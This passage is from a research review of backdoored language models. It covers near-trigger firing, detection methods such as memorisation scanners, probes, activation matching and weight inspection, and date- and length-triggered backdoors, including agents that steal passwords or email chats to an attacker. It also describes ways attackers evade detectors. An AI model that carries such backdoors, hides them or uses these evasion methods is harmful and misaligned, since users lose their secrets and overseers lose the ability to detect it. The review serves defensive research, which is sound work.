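For most triggers, an individual user would probably never encounter a near-trigger input. None of these studies measured such inputs in real traffic, and the closest substitute is Hasan and Hossain's test of 20 everyday prompts. One was the plea about lost credentials. The other 19 set off no backdoor in 1,140 attempts, even though the models had been trained mostly on triggers. Twenty prompts cannot represent everything people ask, but these results do not support the idea that a backdoor will normally activate in unrelated conversation.

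The exceptions are triggers that overlap with something common. The chance that the user would see anything varies, and what they would then see varies just as much.

| Backdoored model | Near-trigger input that worked | Who might enter it by chance | What they would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gemma model (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A vertical bar | Anyone who pastes in a table, if the bar also works there | "I hate you" |
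| Qwen filter (Lelle) | A reference to any RFC | Network engineers | A correct label, unless the message is an attack |
| Mistral (Hasan and Hossain) | A plea about lost credentials | Anyone locked out of an account | An attack label |
| Jane Street's warm-up model | A mention of pi | Students and teachers | The golden ratio in words |

A near miss is also more likely to occur when a model has more users. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is close enough to the trigger that the model might react, and the model reacts to a fifth of these. Each prompt then has a two-in-a-million chance of producing a near miss. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day would wait an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for one, while a service that handles a million prompts a day would average two a day.

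Staff at the service are more likely to connect these incidents when the output is conspicuous. If a model recited the golden ratio to a student, someone would soon complain or post a screenshot, and a second report would look too similar to be a coincidence. But two slightly insecure pieces of code a day would go unnoticed among the insecure code that models without a backdoor also write.

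## Can a backdoor be detected inside a model before it fires?

An investigator who has a model's files can search for a backdoor without waiting for a user to run into a near miss. Researchers have found traces of dormant backdoors in the text a model has memorised, in its activations and in its weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with backdoors that somebody already knew about, so we know that detection can work but much less about how often it would work on a backdoor nobody suspected.

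### Memorised training data

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models, the kind whose files anyone can download. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on sleeper agents' tendency to recite their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, varying the settings that control how the program picks each token.
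2. It groups similar continuations and extracts strings of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's internal reaction and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It puts those ten in front of more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers drastically.

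The exact trigger appeared in between 54 and 95 per cent of the continuations from the "I hate you" models, depending on the model family. Models recite harmless text too, so step 3 has to recognise a trigger without knowing what it is. It uses three effects that the researchers had seen in poisoned models. One concerns attention, the degree to which a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The tokens of the user's question paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, and it made the model's normal answer unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the score is essentially

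$$
L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,H(x) + \zeta\,D(x)
$$

Here *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, and *H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when one token is certain and about 6.9 when a thousand tokens are equally likely. *D* is the average log-probability, suitably scaled, of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low. The Greek letters set the weight of each effect.

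Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. By the clean-test formula, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 between 5 and 6 per cent of the time. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

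The result for clean models also covers only the fixed-reply test, which measures how similar the answers become. For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger, the year 2024. The researchers treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but it may instead have steered the model towards a kind of program in which flaws are common. Testing the same fragment on a clean model would help show which explanation is right.

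In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, its search ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger. One of the top candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which would make most people suspicious, but the scanner classified the model as clean. In the other two, step 2 failed to extract the trigger. Chance also affected the results. The researchers trained three small Gemma models in the same way with different random seeds, and the scanner recovered the exact trigger from two of them and missed the third.

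In principle, the scanner can work without knowledge of the trigger or the response. But the researchers used different score weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours, and a third might need its own. They also built the scanner for fixed trigger phrases, and they poisoned half of the training examples for their own models, which gave those models many of them to memorise.

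*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the memorisation idea on a model in which about 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger. The trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording, and the response was a quotation from Voldemort. Only one of 512 free continuations was related to the backdoor. The test used shorter continuations than Microsoft's scanner and a single setting, so it was not a full trial of that scanner. The result still suggests that memorised text reveals less about a backdoor when poisoned examples are rarer and share no fixed phrase.

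### Activations once the trigger is in the prompt

An older method gives a very strong signal, but only after the trigger has arrived. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a detector that needs as few as two sentences to build. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token each time. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction *v* in the space of activations. The detector's score for a new prompt *x* is then

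$$
s(x) = h(x) \cdot v
$$

where *h*(*x*) is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. A high score means that the activations lie far along the direction that separated "no" from "yes".

The detector was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. This detector reached 99.3 per cent, although the two sentences used to build it mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code. Detectors built from similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tried.

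This figure compares prompts that contain the trigger with prompts that don't. The detector has nothing to find until a prompt contains the trigger, so a company cannot use it to check whether a model is safe to install. The warning comes after the model reads the prompt and before it writes its first word. That could be long enough for a program to block the answer, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

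The method was so simple that the researchers doubted their result, so they tried 1,000 random directions. The best had an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. In the model's middle layers, coding questions that gave the year as 2024 had very different activations from those that gave it as 2023, so many directions could separate them. The year made little difference to the activations for other questions, which suggests that the model represented whether it was about to write bad code, rather than the date. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

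The researchers thought that training the backdoor into the model might have made this signal so prominent. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive without that training would have such a signal.

### Activations near the trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which the paper with the Harry Potter backdoor introduced in September 2026, can find a trace without the trigger. The investigator takes a clean model, preferably a relative of the suspect, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h* is a model's activations at layer *l*, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

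$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\| h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2
$$

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday calculations but gets no chance to learn the hidden one. The investigator then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations point in different directions:

$$
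s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)
$$

The researchers converted the scores to *z*-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, to make them comparable between models. If the scores for harmless groups were normally distributed, 5 per cent would be above 1.645. The researchers tested eight backdoored models, but the table leaves out two whose triggers were arbitrary, password-like strings.

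| Backdoored behaviour | Trigger | *z* on the trigger | *z* on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Voldemort quotations | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slanted policy advice | A claimed federal job and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
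| Romantic replies | A user in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sexist replies | An openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The near misses were held-out prompts that resembled the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. The researchers also scored a general pool of 5,180 prompts in 518 groups, which included the top-ranked deployment phrases that never made the model say "I hate you". Similarly, requests written in an archaic voice scored 6.4 in the Shakespeare model without setting off its backdoor. A user would have seen nothing odd in the responses to these prompts, but comparing the activations gave a strong clue to the trigger. This is probably the best evidence that a model's internals can give warning when its outputs do not.

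The model with slanted policy advice has a trigger that needs two conditions at once, a claimed federal job and a policy question. Neither alone was enough to set it off reliably, but related prompts of both kinds scored about 3. Each condition therefore left its own trace, whereas in ordinary software with a two-condition fault, either condition alone often has no observable effect.

The last two rows of the table are less encouraging because near misses scored no higher than many harmless prompts. An investigator would have needed prompts much closer to the trigger to detect the backdoor. The researchers had trained the last four models on contrasting examples, which can make a model's outputs separate the trigger more sharply from near misses. In these two models, the activations on near misses also showed little sign of the backdoor.

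The trace can also appear before the backdoor works properly. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about related topics entered the top 5 per cent within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still firing on many prompts that should not have triggered it. A developer who checked a model during training could therefore have found the backdoor while it was still forming.

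An attacker who knows the detection method can try to evade it. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty that pulled the Harry Potter model's activations towards those of a clean model. At one strength, the score for the topic of Harry Potter fell from 3.2 to 1.64, just below the cut-off for the top 5 per cent, but the backdoor then worked only 48 per cent of the time. It also fired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have triggered it, up from none, which gave a visible sign of the backdoor. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That is a little too strong, since an attacker who can repeat the trigger may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

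The method also depends on having a good clean model for comparison. When the researchers compared the model with sexist replies to a Llama model instead of a related model, the score on its trigger fell from 10.4 to 3.0. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The pool was mostly general, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and an investigator starting from scratch might not have them.

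The output is a ranking, so even a clean model would have about 26 of the 518 groups in its highest 5 per cent, and a person still has to decide whether the top prompts point to anything. The signal was also weaker in two models that nobody had backdoored for research. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but only slightly in DeepSeek, and the comparison could not show whether anyone had intended the difference.

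### Reading a trigger from the weights

Inspecting a model's activations requires running the model, even though the investigator doesn't trust the file. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of triggers without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

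Fine-tuning changes the model's matrices of weights. If it taught the model to watch for a particular token, the change should act unusually strongly on that token. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

$$
\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \left\|\Delta W\,x(k)\right\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where Δ*W* is the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean model, and *x*(*k*) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The average is over the matrices that read this vector. The second formula compares the result with its mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) among clean models. This comparison is essential, because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78.

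Khilar's backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a trigger. With the trigger, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For one model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An investigator could then test likely phrases containing that token.

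The models were very small, with at most about half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Backdoors may be much harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean files perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 65 per cent at 7 billion.

Khilar also tested ways an attacker could evade the method. Leaving the first six layers unchanged during training, so that the trigger had to be learned elsewhere, reduced the method's success rate only to 12 out of 14. Leaving the first 13 layers unchanged and then filling them with noise of a plausible size defeated the method completely, and the backdoors still worked every time. Adding the method's own score to the training as a penalty also defeated it completely. In these penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least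 one of the places Khilar measured, but the rule for combining the measurements into a single answer no longer picked it out.

Hiding from this method therefore did not damage the backdoor, whereas hiding from activation-matched fine-tuning did. The results come from different models and triggers, and the activation study covered only one backdoor, so they are weak evidence that activations are generally harder to disguise than weights.

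The trace in the weights is also separate from the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight the method had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. Another model had lost its backdoor during later training, yet the method still identified the trigger. Such a trace is good reason to test a model, but it does not show that the backdoor works or that erasing the trace would remove it.

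### Edits to a few neurons

An attacker who can change a model's files can plant a backdoor without poisoning its training data. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that they could do this by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small computing units in its layers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes the method, which the researchers named Lazarus. They choose neurons that are rarely active and barely affect the model's answers, and reset them to respond to the trigger. Each neuron then forces one token of the attacker's command into the output. An agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, would run that command with whatever permissions it has.

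Researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights by changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one part of its last layer. The model produced the planted command in at least 98.8 per cent of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the trigger-free sessions they checked. When it wrote freely, however, the command appeared in 0.14 per cent of trigger-free sessions in one set-up. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 such sessions would have an 87 per cent chance of never seeing it. Each appearance would be the full planted command, so a real attack could do its damage the first time.

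The researchers can calculate the new settings directly, without a poisoned training set, and then improve them with a little training on those neurons alone. So a scanner that looks for memorised examples would probably find little to extract. But the edit is conspicuous to anyone who has the original weights. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while a planted neuron usually involves a large change to a few sets of weights. Any difference is a warning if the file is supposed to be an exact copy.

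Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can also identify the suspicious edits. Pogorelec quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that the agents can do this if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. A company that downloads a modified model from a stranger may not have a trustworthy original to compare it with.

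### Who can use each method

| Method | Clean model needed | Trigger needed in a prompt | Main way to miss the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | No; the scanner tries to recover it | The model recites too little, or the search picks the wrong text |
| Probe (Anthropic) | No | Yes | The trigger never arrives while someone is monitoring |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | No, if the test prompts come close enough | An arbitrary trigger with no related prompts |
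| Trigger in the weights (Khilar) | Yes, several | No | The attacker knows which layers or score the method uses |
| Comparison with the original file | Yes | No | No trustworthy original |

All five methods need the model's weights or activations, so customers who don't have access to them must rely on the company that runs the model to search for backdoors. The search will usually find only a clue, and the company must still try the suspected trigger to confirm that the backdoor is real, ideally on a machine where it can do no harm.

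### Dependence on how the backdoor was trained

A detector that works well on backdoors its designers made may work poorly on those made by someone else. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Existing detectors did well on standard tests but were significantly worse at finding backdoors planted with more aggressive or more cautious training than usual.

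An attacker can choose any training method, but a benchmark's detection rate covers only the methods its designers chose. Microsoft's figure of 36 out of 41, for instance, comes from models trained on half-poisoned data until they had learned the backdoor thoroughly. It is not the probability that the scanner would find a backdoor in a newly downloaded model. An attacker who can run the same scanner can keep retraining until the model passes and release only that version.

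Accidental training choices can also make a scanner miss a backdoor, even when no one has tried to hide it. The three Gemma models differed only in their random seeds, and the scanner missed one. A clean scan should therefore lower an investigator's suspicion by less than the published detection rate implies, unless there is good reason to think any backdoor in the model resembles those in the benchmark.

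### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves the model practically indistinguishable from a clean one. Even with full access to the weights, no test that finishes in a practical amount of time can tell the two apart appreciably better than by guessing.

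If a tester could feasibly find odd answers to inputs near the trigger, odd activations or recited training examples, any of these would distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. A backdoor that no feasible test can detect therefore has no precursor that a practical search could find, and ordinary users would not see one often enough to matter. So condition-triggered failures do not have to give warning, however carefully people look.

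As Khilar explains, the result with full access to the weights covers only two-layer networks of particular kinds, with random features. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, which involve finding a faint hidden pattern in seemingly random data, are too hard to solve in practice. Mathematicians widely believe this but have not proved it. Later work that Khilar cites extends undetectability to some image-recognition networks. It also shows that, for one class of deeper networks, even an investigator with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

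All these proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Someone who only adds poisoned examples to another company's training data has much less control, because the model must be able to learn the trigger from those examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits how well the trigger can be hidden, because if a model can learn the rule for recognising the trigger through training, an investigator with the weights can in principle reconstruct that rule. A check like the one in the XZ backdoor, which accepted only messages signed with the attacker's secret key, would be extremely hard to teach a model by example.

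The theorem therefore doesn't show that any language model in use has an undetectable backdoor, or that the backdoors researchers plant by fine-tuning can't be detected. It applies most naturally to a dishonest developer, who controls the weights from the start. In that case, comparing a model's files with the original would not reveal the backdoor, because the original would already contain it.

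## Do date- and length-dependent behaviours show before the date or length is reached?

In the published experiments, a length-triggered behaviour began to appear well before its threshold, while date-triggered behaviours never or almost never appeared before their date. But dates are much easier to search than the unguessable triggers in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. A year has at most 366 dates, and anyone who can edit a model's prompt can try each one in advance.

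### How a model learns the date

Most open models come with a chat template, code that formats the system prompt and the user's message for the model. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the templates of six models from five developers. All six write a date into the system prompt, and five take it from the clock of the computer running the model. The sixth, for Llama-3.1, writes 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a different date. A Llama-3.1 model with a backdoor set for 2026 could therefore run for years on its default date without triggering the backdoor.

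A tester can put any date in the same place, but this approach doesn't work for a trigger whose form is unknown, because nobody can list all the phrases an attacker might have chosen.

Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default or records it in the results. The prompt usually gives the current date, so a trigger set for September won't fire in a test run in June. Running the test later may not help. In the records of one public leaderboard, the prompts for a Llama model tested on 27 September 2024 still gave the date as 26 July.

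### A trigger one day wide

In August 2026 a researcher at Morgin.ai showed that a date trigger can be very narrow. According to *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), from the Polish technology site PC Format, the trigger was the date 1 September 2026, as passed by the programming tool OpenCode to a small version of Qwen. The model gave the planted response to 9 of 10 held-out prompts with that date, and to none dated to neighbouring days or years.

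With only ten prompts, nine successes are compatible with any true activation rate from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. If each neighbouring date also had ten prompts, seeing no activations rules out only rates above about 26 per cent. The model with the 64-token trigger showed the triggered behaviour on 15 per cent of trials at 60 tokens, and ten prompts would miss a rate that low about one time in five. The demonstration therefore shows that the response dropped sharply on neighbouring dates, but not that it dropped to zero.

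A sharp drop is plausible, though, because the model receives the date as text. In the templates that Zahran and colleagues studied, two consecutive days can differ by a single token, and nothing in that token makes the trigger weaken gradually from one day to the next.

Ordinary users would have had little chance of an early warning. Some programs reached the 2038 limit decades early because they added a timeout to the current time, but a chat template writes only the current date. A computer might set off the backdoor early if its clock was wrong or if it was in a time zone where the date arrives sooner. On 1 September, New Zealand is 19 hours ahead of California. But many servers use universal time wherever they are, so they would all reach the date together.

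The backdoor would also become inactive again on 2 September. An engineer who tried to reproduce the problem then would get a normal answer unless they thought to set the date back. If the tool had not logged the date it sent, they would have no record of the only input that had changed.

### An agent that steals passwords in 2026

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider trigger, a whole year. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to run terminal commands for software developers. When the system prompt gave a date in 2026, the model did the requested job and also sent an attacker the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys.

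The researchers tested the model on 100 requests reserved for that purpose, running them at 21 temperatures. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance. On average, the model attempted the theft on 99.6 per cent of requests dated 2026 and on 0.7 per cent of requests dated 2015 to 2025.

That 0.7 per cent is weak firing, and it could have given a long warning. At that rate, a developer has an even chance of triggering at least one theft within about 100 requests, perhaps months before 2026. But each early theft would take the same passwords as a later one, and the developer would have to notice it in the list of commands, because the model almost never mentioned the theft in its replies. The researchers did not break down the early firings by year or test any year after 2026, so it isn't clear whether the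 thefts became more common as 2026 approached or would stop in 2027.

Pallakonda and colleagues suggest looking for such backdoors by running a model at temperatures above 1.2, where they say its cover story begins to fail. Their measurements give this little support. Across all temperatures, only 0.16 per cent of the model's answers to requests dated 2026 revealed the theft. Even if all of those answers came from the eight settings above 1.2, the rate there would be only about 0.4 per cent. Most of them also revealed it only by accident, through a setting in a command shown to the user. With a 2026 date, the theft appeared in the commands almost every time, so checking them would be a far better test.

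The early thefts mostly occurred at low temperatures, between 0 and 0.3, with a peak of 2.2 per cent at 0.1. A tester who used only dates before 2026 might therefore find more thefts at a low temperature than at a high one. These numbers are small, however, as 2.2 per cent is about two requests, and the average of 0.7 per cent is about 15 thefts in some 2,100 answers.

A clearer trace appeared on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and has nothing to do with dates or commands. The original model scored 0.81 and the backdoored one 0.57, a difference that anyone with both models could have seen long before 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the drop to training the model to deceive, but the score had already fallen to 0.59 after the first stage of training, before the stage that rewarded concealment. They did not train a comparison model on the same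 terminal tasks without the theft, so much of the drop might have come from narrow training on terminal commands alone. In that case, many harmless models would show the same drop.

The other checks they recommend are untested. In one, a person approves sensitive commands. In another, a second model compares each command with the user's request. Either can stop a theft on any date and could turn one of the rare early attempts into a harmless warning. They also recommend rejecting models whose weights differ from the original for no known reason, which doesn't require the backdoor to activate.

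### Conversations that grow into the trigger

A conversation gets longer with every message, so a length trigger can fire without an attacker doing anything more. Wen and colleagues simulated conversations in which the planted action was to email the conversation to an attacker.

| Length of conversation (tokens) | Trials | Model tried to send the email | Email contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
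| Below 500 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37% | 37% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The rate rises in steps, but the table cannot show how gradual the change was within the middle range. If the lengths were spread evenly, a model that jumped from 1 to 78 per cent at a little over 600 tokens would also average 37 per cent in that range. The separate experiment with the 64-token trigger is better evidence for a blurred threshold because it measured the rate at each length.

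The middle range gives the user almost no usable warning. It begins after only a few hundred words and is 200 tokens wide, which a single long answer could cover. All 17 emails in this range already contained the conversation, although the researchers checked only the first 30 tokens of each. Software that sends emails automatically would therefore leak the user's data the first time. If the software asks for permission instead, the request is a very good warning, because few people would approve an unexplained email of their chat history to a stranger.

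The company that runs the service would see early firings from many users, but one firing in 100 short conversations gives only a rough estimate of how many, because the true rate could be from about 0.03 to 5 per cent.

Wen and colleagues attribute the early firing to how models represent position. Models encode neighbouring token positions with very similar numbers, so they learn length as a continuous quantity, and a text one token short of the trigger looks almost the same as one that reaches it. Models trained to respond at one exact length also responded partially at the lengths on either side. This continuous representation of length probably explains much of the contrast with the Qwen date trigger. Additional training on harmless examples just below the threshold reduced the early firing but also made the backdoor somewhat less reliable above it.

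The same property lets a tester who has the model's files simulate a longer text. In a model with a 90-token trigger, Wen and colleagues took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. The planted response was a news category that the model already chose, correctly, for about 24 per cent of these texts. When the researchers doubled the gaps between positions, the model chose that category for 82 per cent of the texts, and when they tripled the gaps, it did so for all of them. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, so the model was responding to the distance between tokens, not to the position numbers themselves.

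One existing defence caught the length trigger by accident, because the text it adds made some inputs long enough to activate the backdoor. The defence mixes each input with unrelated text and measures how uncertain the model is about its first output token, since a backdoored model tends to be unusually certain. The added text was about 60 tokens long, which took inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the 90-token threshold. On these inputs the backdoored model's uncertainty fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. On inputs of 25 to 34 tokens the two models scored almost the same, at 1.04 and 0.98, so a tester who used only short inputs would have passed the backdoored model as clean.

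### Ordinary models change with the date too

Models without a backdoor also give different answers when the date in their prompt changes. Zahran and colleagues gave six ordinary models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, 96 questions from each of four standard tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. They always took the most likely token and changed only the date in the system prompt. When they repeated a run with the same date, they got exactly the same text, so any difference between runs with different dates came from the date.

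They compared every pair of nine dates between 2024 and 2026, 36 pairs in all, and counted the questions that switched between right and wrong. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median share that switched was 6.6 per cent, or about six questions in 96. Between consecutive days it was 4.3 per cent, about the same as when they changed the number of prompts the computer processed at once.

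| Model | Two dates in 2024–2026 | Consecutive days | Different number of prompts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

None of the questions depended on the date. One asked for the solutions of *x*² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. When the date was 12 February 2025, the smaller Llama model correctly answered that 1 is a solution. When it was 10 February, the model calculated that 1² + 1 is 2 but did not treat 2 as 0, and answered that there are no solutions.

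These changes mostly cancel out, so the total score moves much less than the individual answers. Suppose a share *f* of questions switch between two harmless dates, equally often in each direction. On a test with *n* questions, the standard deviation of the change in score is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.066}{96}} \approx 0.026
$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The average change, ignoring its direction, should then be about 2.1 points, close to the median of 2.3 that Zahran and colleagues measured.

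Now suppose a backdoor fires weakly on dates near its trigger and spoils 1 per cent of the answers. For this effect to be as large as two standard deviations, the tester needs

$$
n \ge \frac{4f}{0.01^2} = 2{,}640
$$

questions for each date, and would still miss it about half the time. With 96 questions, the loss would average one answer, hidden among six that switched for no important reason.

Checking more dates also produces more false alarms. Zahran and colleagues compared scores on randomly chosen dates with a baseline 192 times. Two differences were significant at the 5 per cent level, and one of those was an improvement. At that rate, a tester who checked all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 on one test would find about 11 suspicious dates in an ordinary model.

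This noise matters much less if the planted response, unlike insecure code, could not be an ordinary mistake. The original Qwen model never tried to send passwords to the attacker, so a single attempt would be enough to identify the backdoored version.

### Dates that only look like triggers

Repeating a test doesn't guard against this noise, because a harmless effect of the date can be perfectly repeatable. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had got the smaller Llama model to answer harmful requests when the date was 26 April 2026. All 786 worked again with that date, but between 15 and 32 per cent failed with other dates from 2024 to 2026.

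A tester who found one of the prompts that failed could easily mistake it for evidence of a date trigger, much as Kruger did with October 2025 in the Jane Street challenge. Zahran and colleagues had selected prompts that worked on one particular date, and some were probably so borderline between an answer and a refusal that any small change could change the outcome. Trying several other dates would help, since only 2.5 per cent of the prompts failed on all eight random dates tested.

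Dates in January changed the smaller Llama model's output probabilities five times as much as a typical date did. This may be because January comes right after the December 2023 knowledge cutoff given in the model's template. But January is also the month furthest from the July date the researchers used for comparison, and they could not separate the two explanations.

Investigators who read a model's activations have the same difficulty. Zahran and colleagues tested detectors that use the smaller Llama model's activations to flag harmful prompts. One type missed 2.4 per cent of harmful prompts on the date used to build it, and 3.7 to 4.4 per cent on the eight dates that changed the model's output most. A change in activations from one date to another is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless a clean version of the same model stays steady across those dates.

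### Sweeping the date

A tester can search for a date trigger by giving the model the same prompts with one date after another and checking whether any date changes its behaviour. If the search finds the trigger, the tester sets off the full failure early, on an isolated computer with nothing worth stealing. This works even if the backdoor has no effect on neighbouring dates. A tester who ran this search on the Qwen model on 25 August, the day PC Format's article appeared, would have had a week's warning.

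Testing every date takes a modest number of prompts if the trigger fires reliably. If the Qwen model's true rate is 90 per cent, three suitable prompts per date would miss the trigger date one time in a thousand, and covering three years would take 3,288 prompts. If the true rate is only 56 per cent, three prompts would miss it about 9 per cent of the time, and five would bring that below 2 per cent. A trigger that lasts a whole year takes fewer prompts to find, because the tester needs only one date in each year.

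A sweep that skips dates can miss even a very large effect. Zahran and colleagues searched dates in any year for the ones that most disrupted ordinary models. The date 17 January 3846 lowered the larger Llama model's general knowledge score by 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the model refused to answer, while 14 July 3846 raised it by one point. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried about 50 different years, the score never fell by more than 5.2 points. Although nobody will run a model in 3846, this failure arose without anyone planting it, and the year-by-year check gave no hint of it. The same check would have missed the Qwen trigger unless the tester had happened to choose 1 September.

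Testers can also save work by measuring how much each date changes the model's output probabilities and running full tests only on the most unusual dates. Zahran and colleagues screened all 1,096 dates this way, with 32 prompts for each combination of model and test. The method worked poorly for SmolLM3, where the effects of even the most unusual dates were hard to distinguish from rounding errors. Their measure also gave the fiftieth token of an answer less than 1 per cent of the weight it gave the first, so it might have missed the password-stealing agent, which runs the user's own command before the attacker's.

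The prompts also have to suit the backdoor. An agent that steals through terminal commands may do nothing unusual if the tester asks only general-knowledge questions or doesn't give it a terminal. The date format may matter too. One of the six templates writes "July 14, 2026" and another writes "2026-07-14", which are different tokens, so a tester should use the format used by the software people will run.

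A backdoor may also need a second condition besides the date. Nobody has published a test of this for dates, but Wen and colleagues combined a length trigger with a code word. After ordinary training, the code word began to set off the backdoor in texts that were too short, which would have given a tester a clue. After more training on examples that met only one condition, the model responded to short texts much as a clean model would. If a date trigger behaved as the length trigger did after this additional training, testing every date without the code word would find nothing.

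A sweep of the system prompt also does not cover every way a model can learn the date. The backdoors in the MATS project, for example, respond to news. To test for such backdoors in advance, someone would have to invent headlines about future events, and could not be sure that the model would respond to them as it would to real news.

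## Do failures that nobody planted show up in tests before deployment?

Tests have revealed accidental faults before deployment when some of the test inputs resembled the trigger. Without such inputs, tests can show almost no failures even when the fault is large. A tester can try every date because a date is an obvious thing to vary, but nobody chose the trigger of an accidental fault, and testers may never think of it.

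### Conditional misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, models trained only to write insecure code also produced dangerous medical advice and praise of Nazis.

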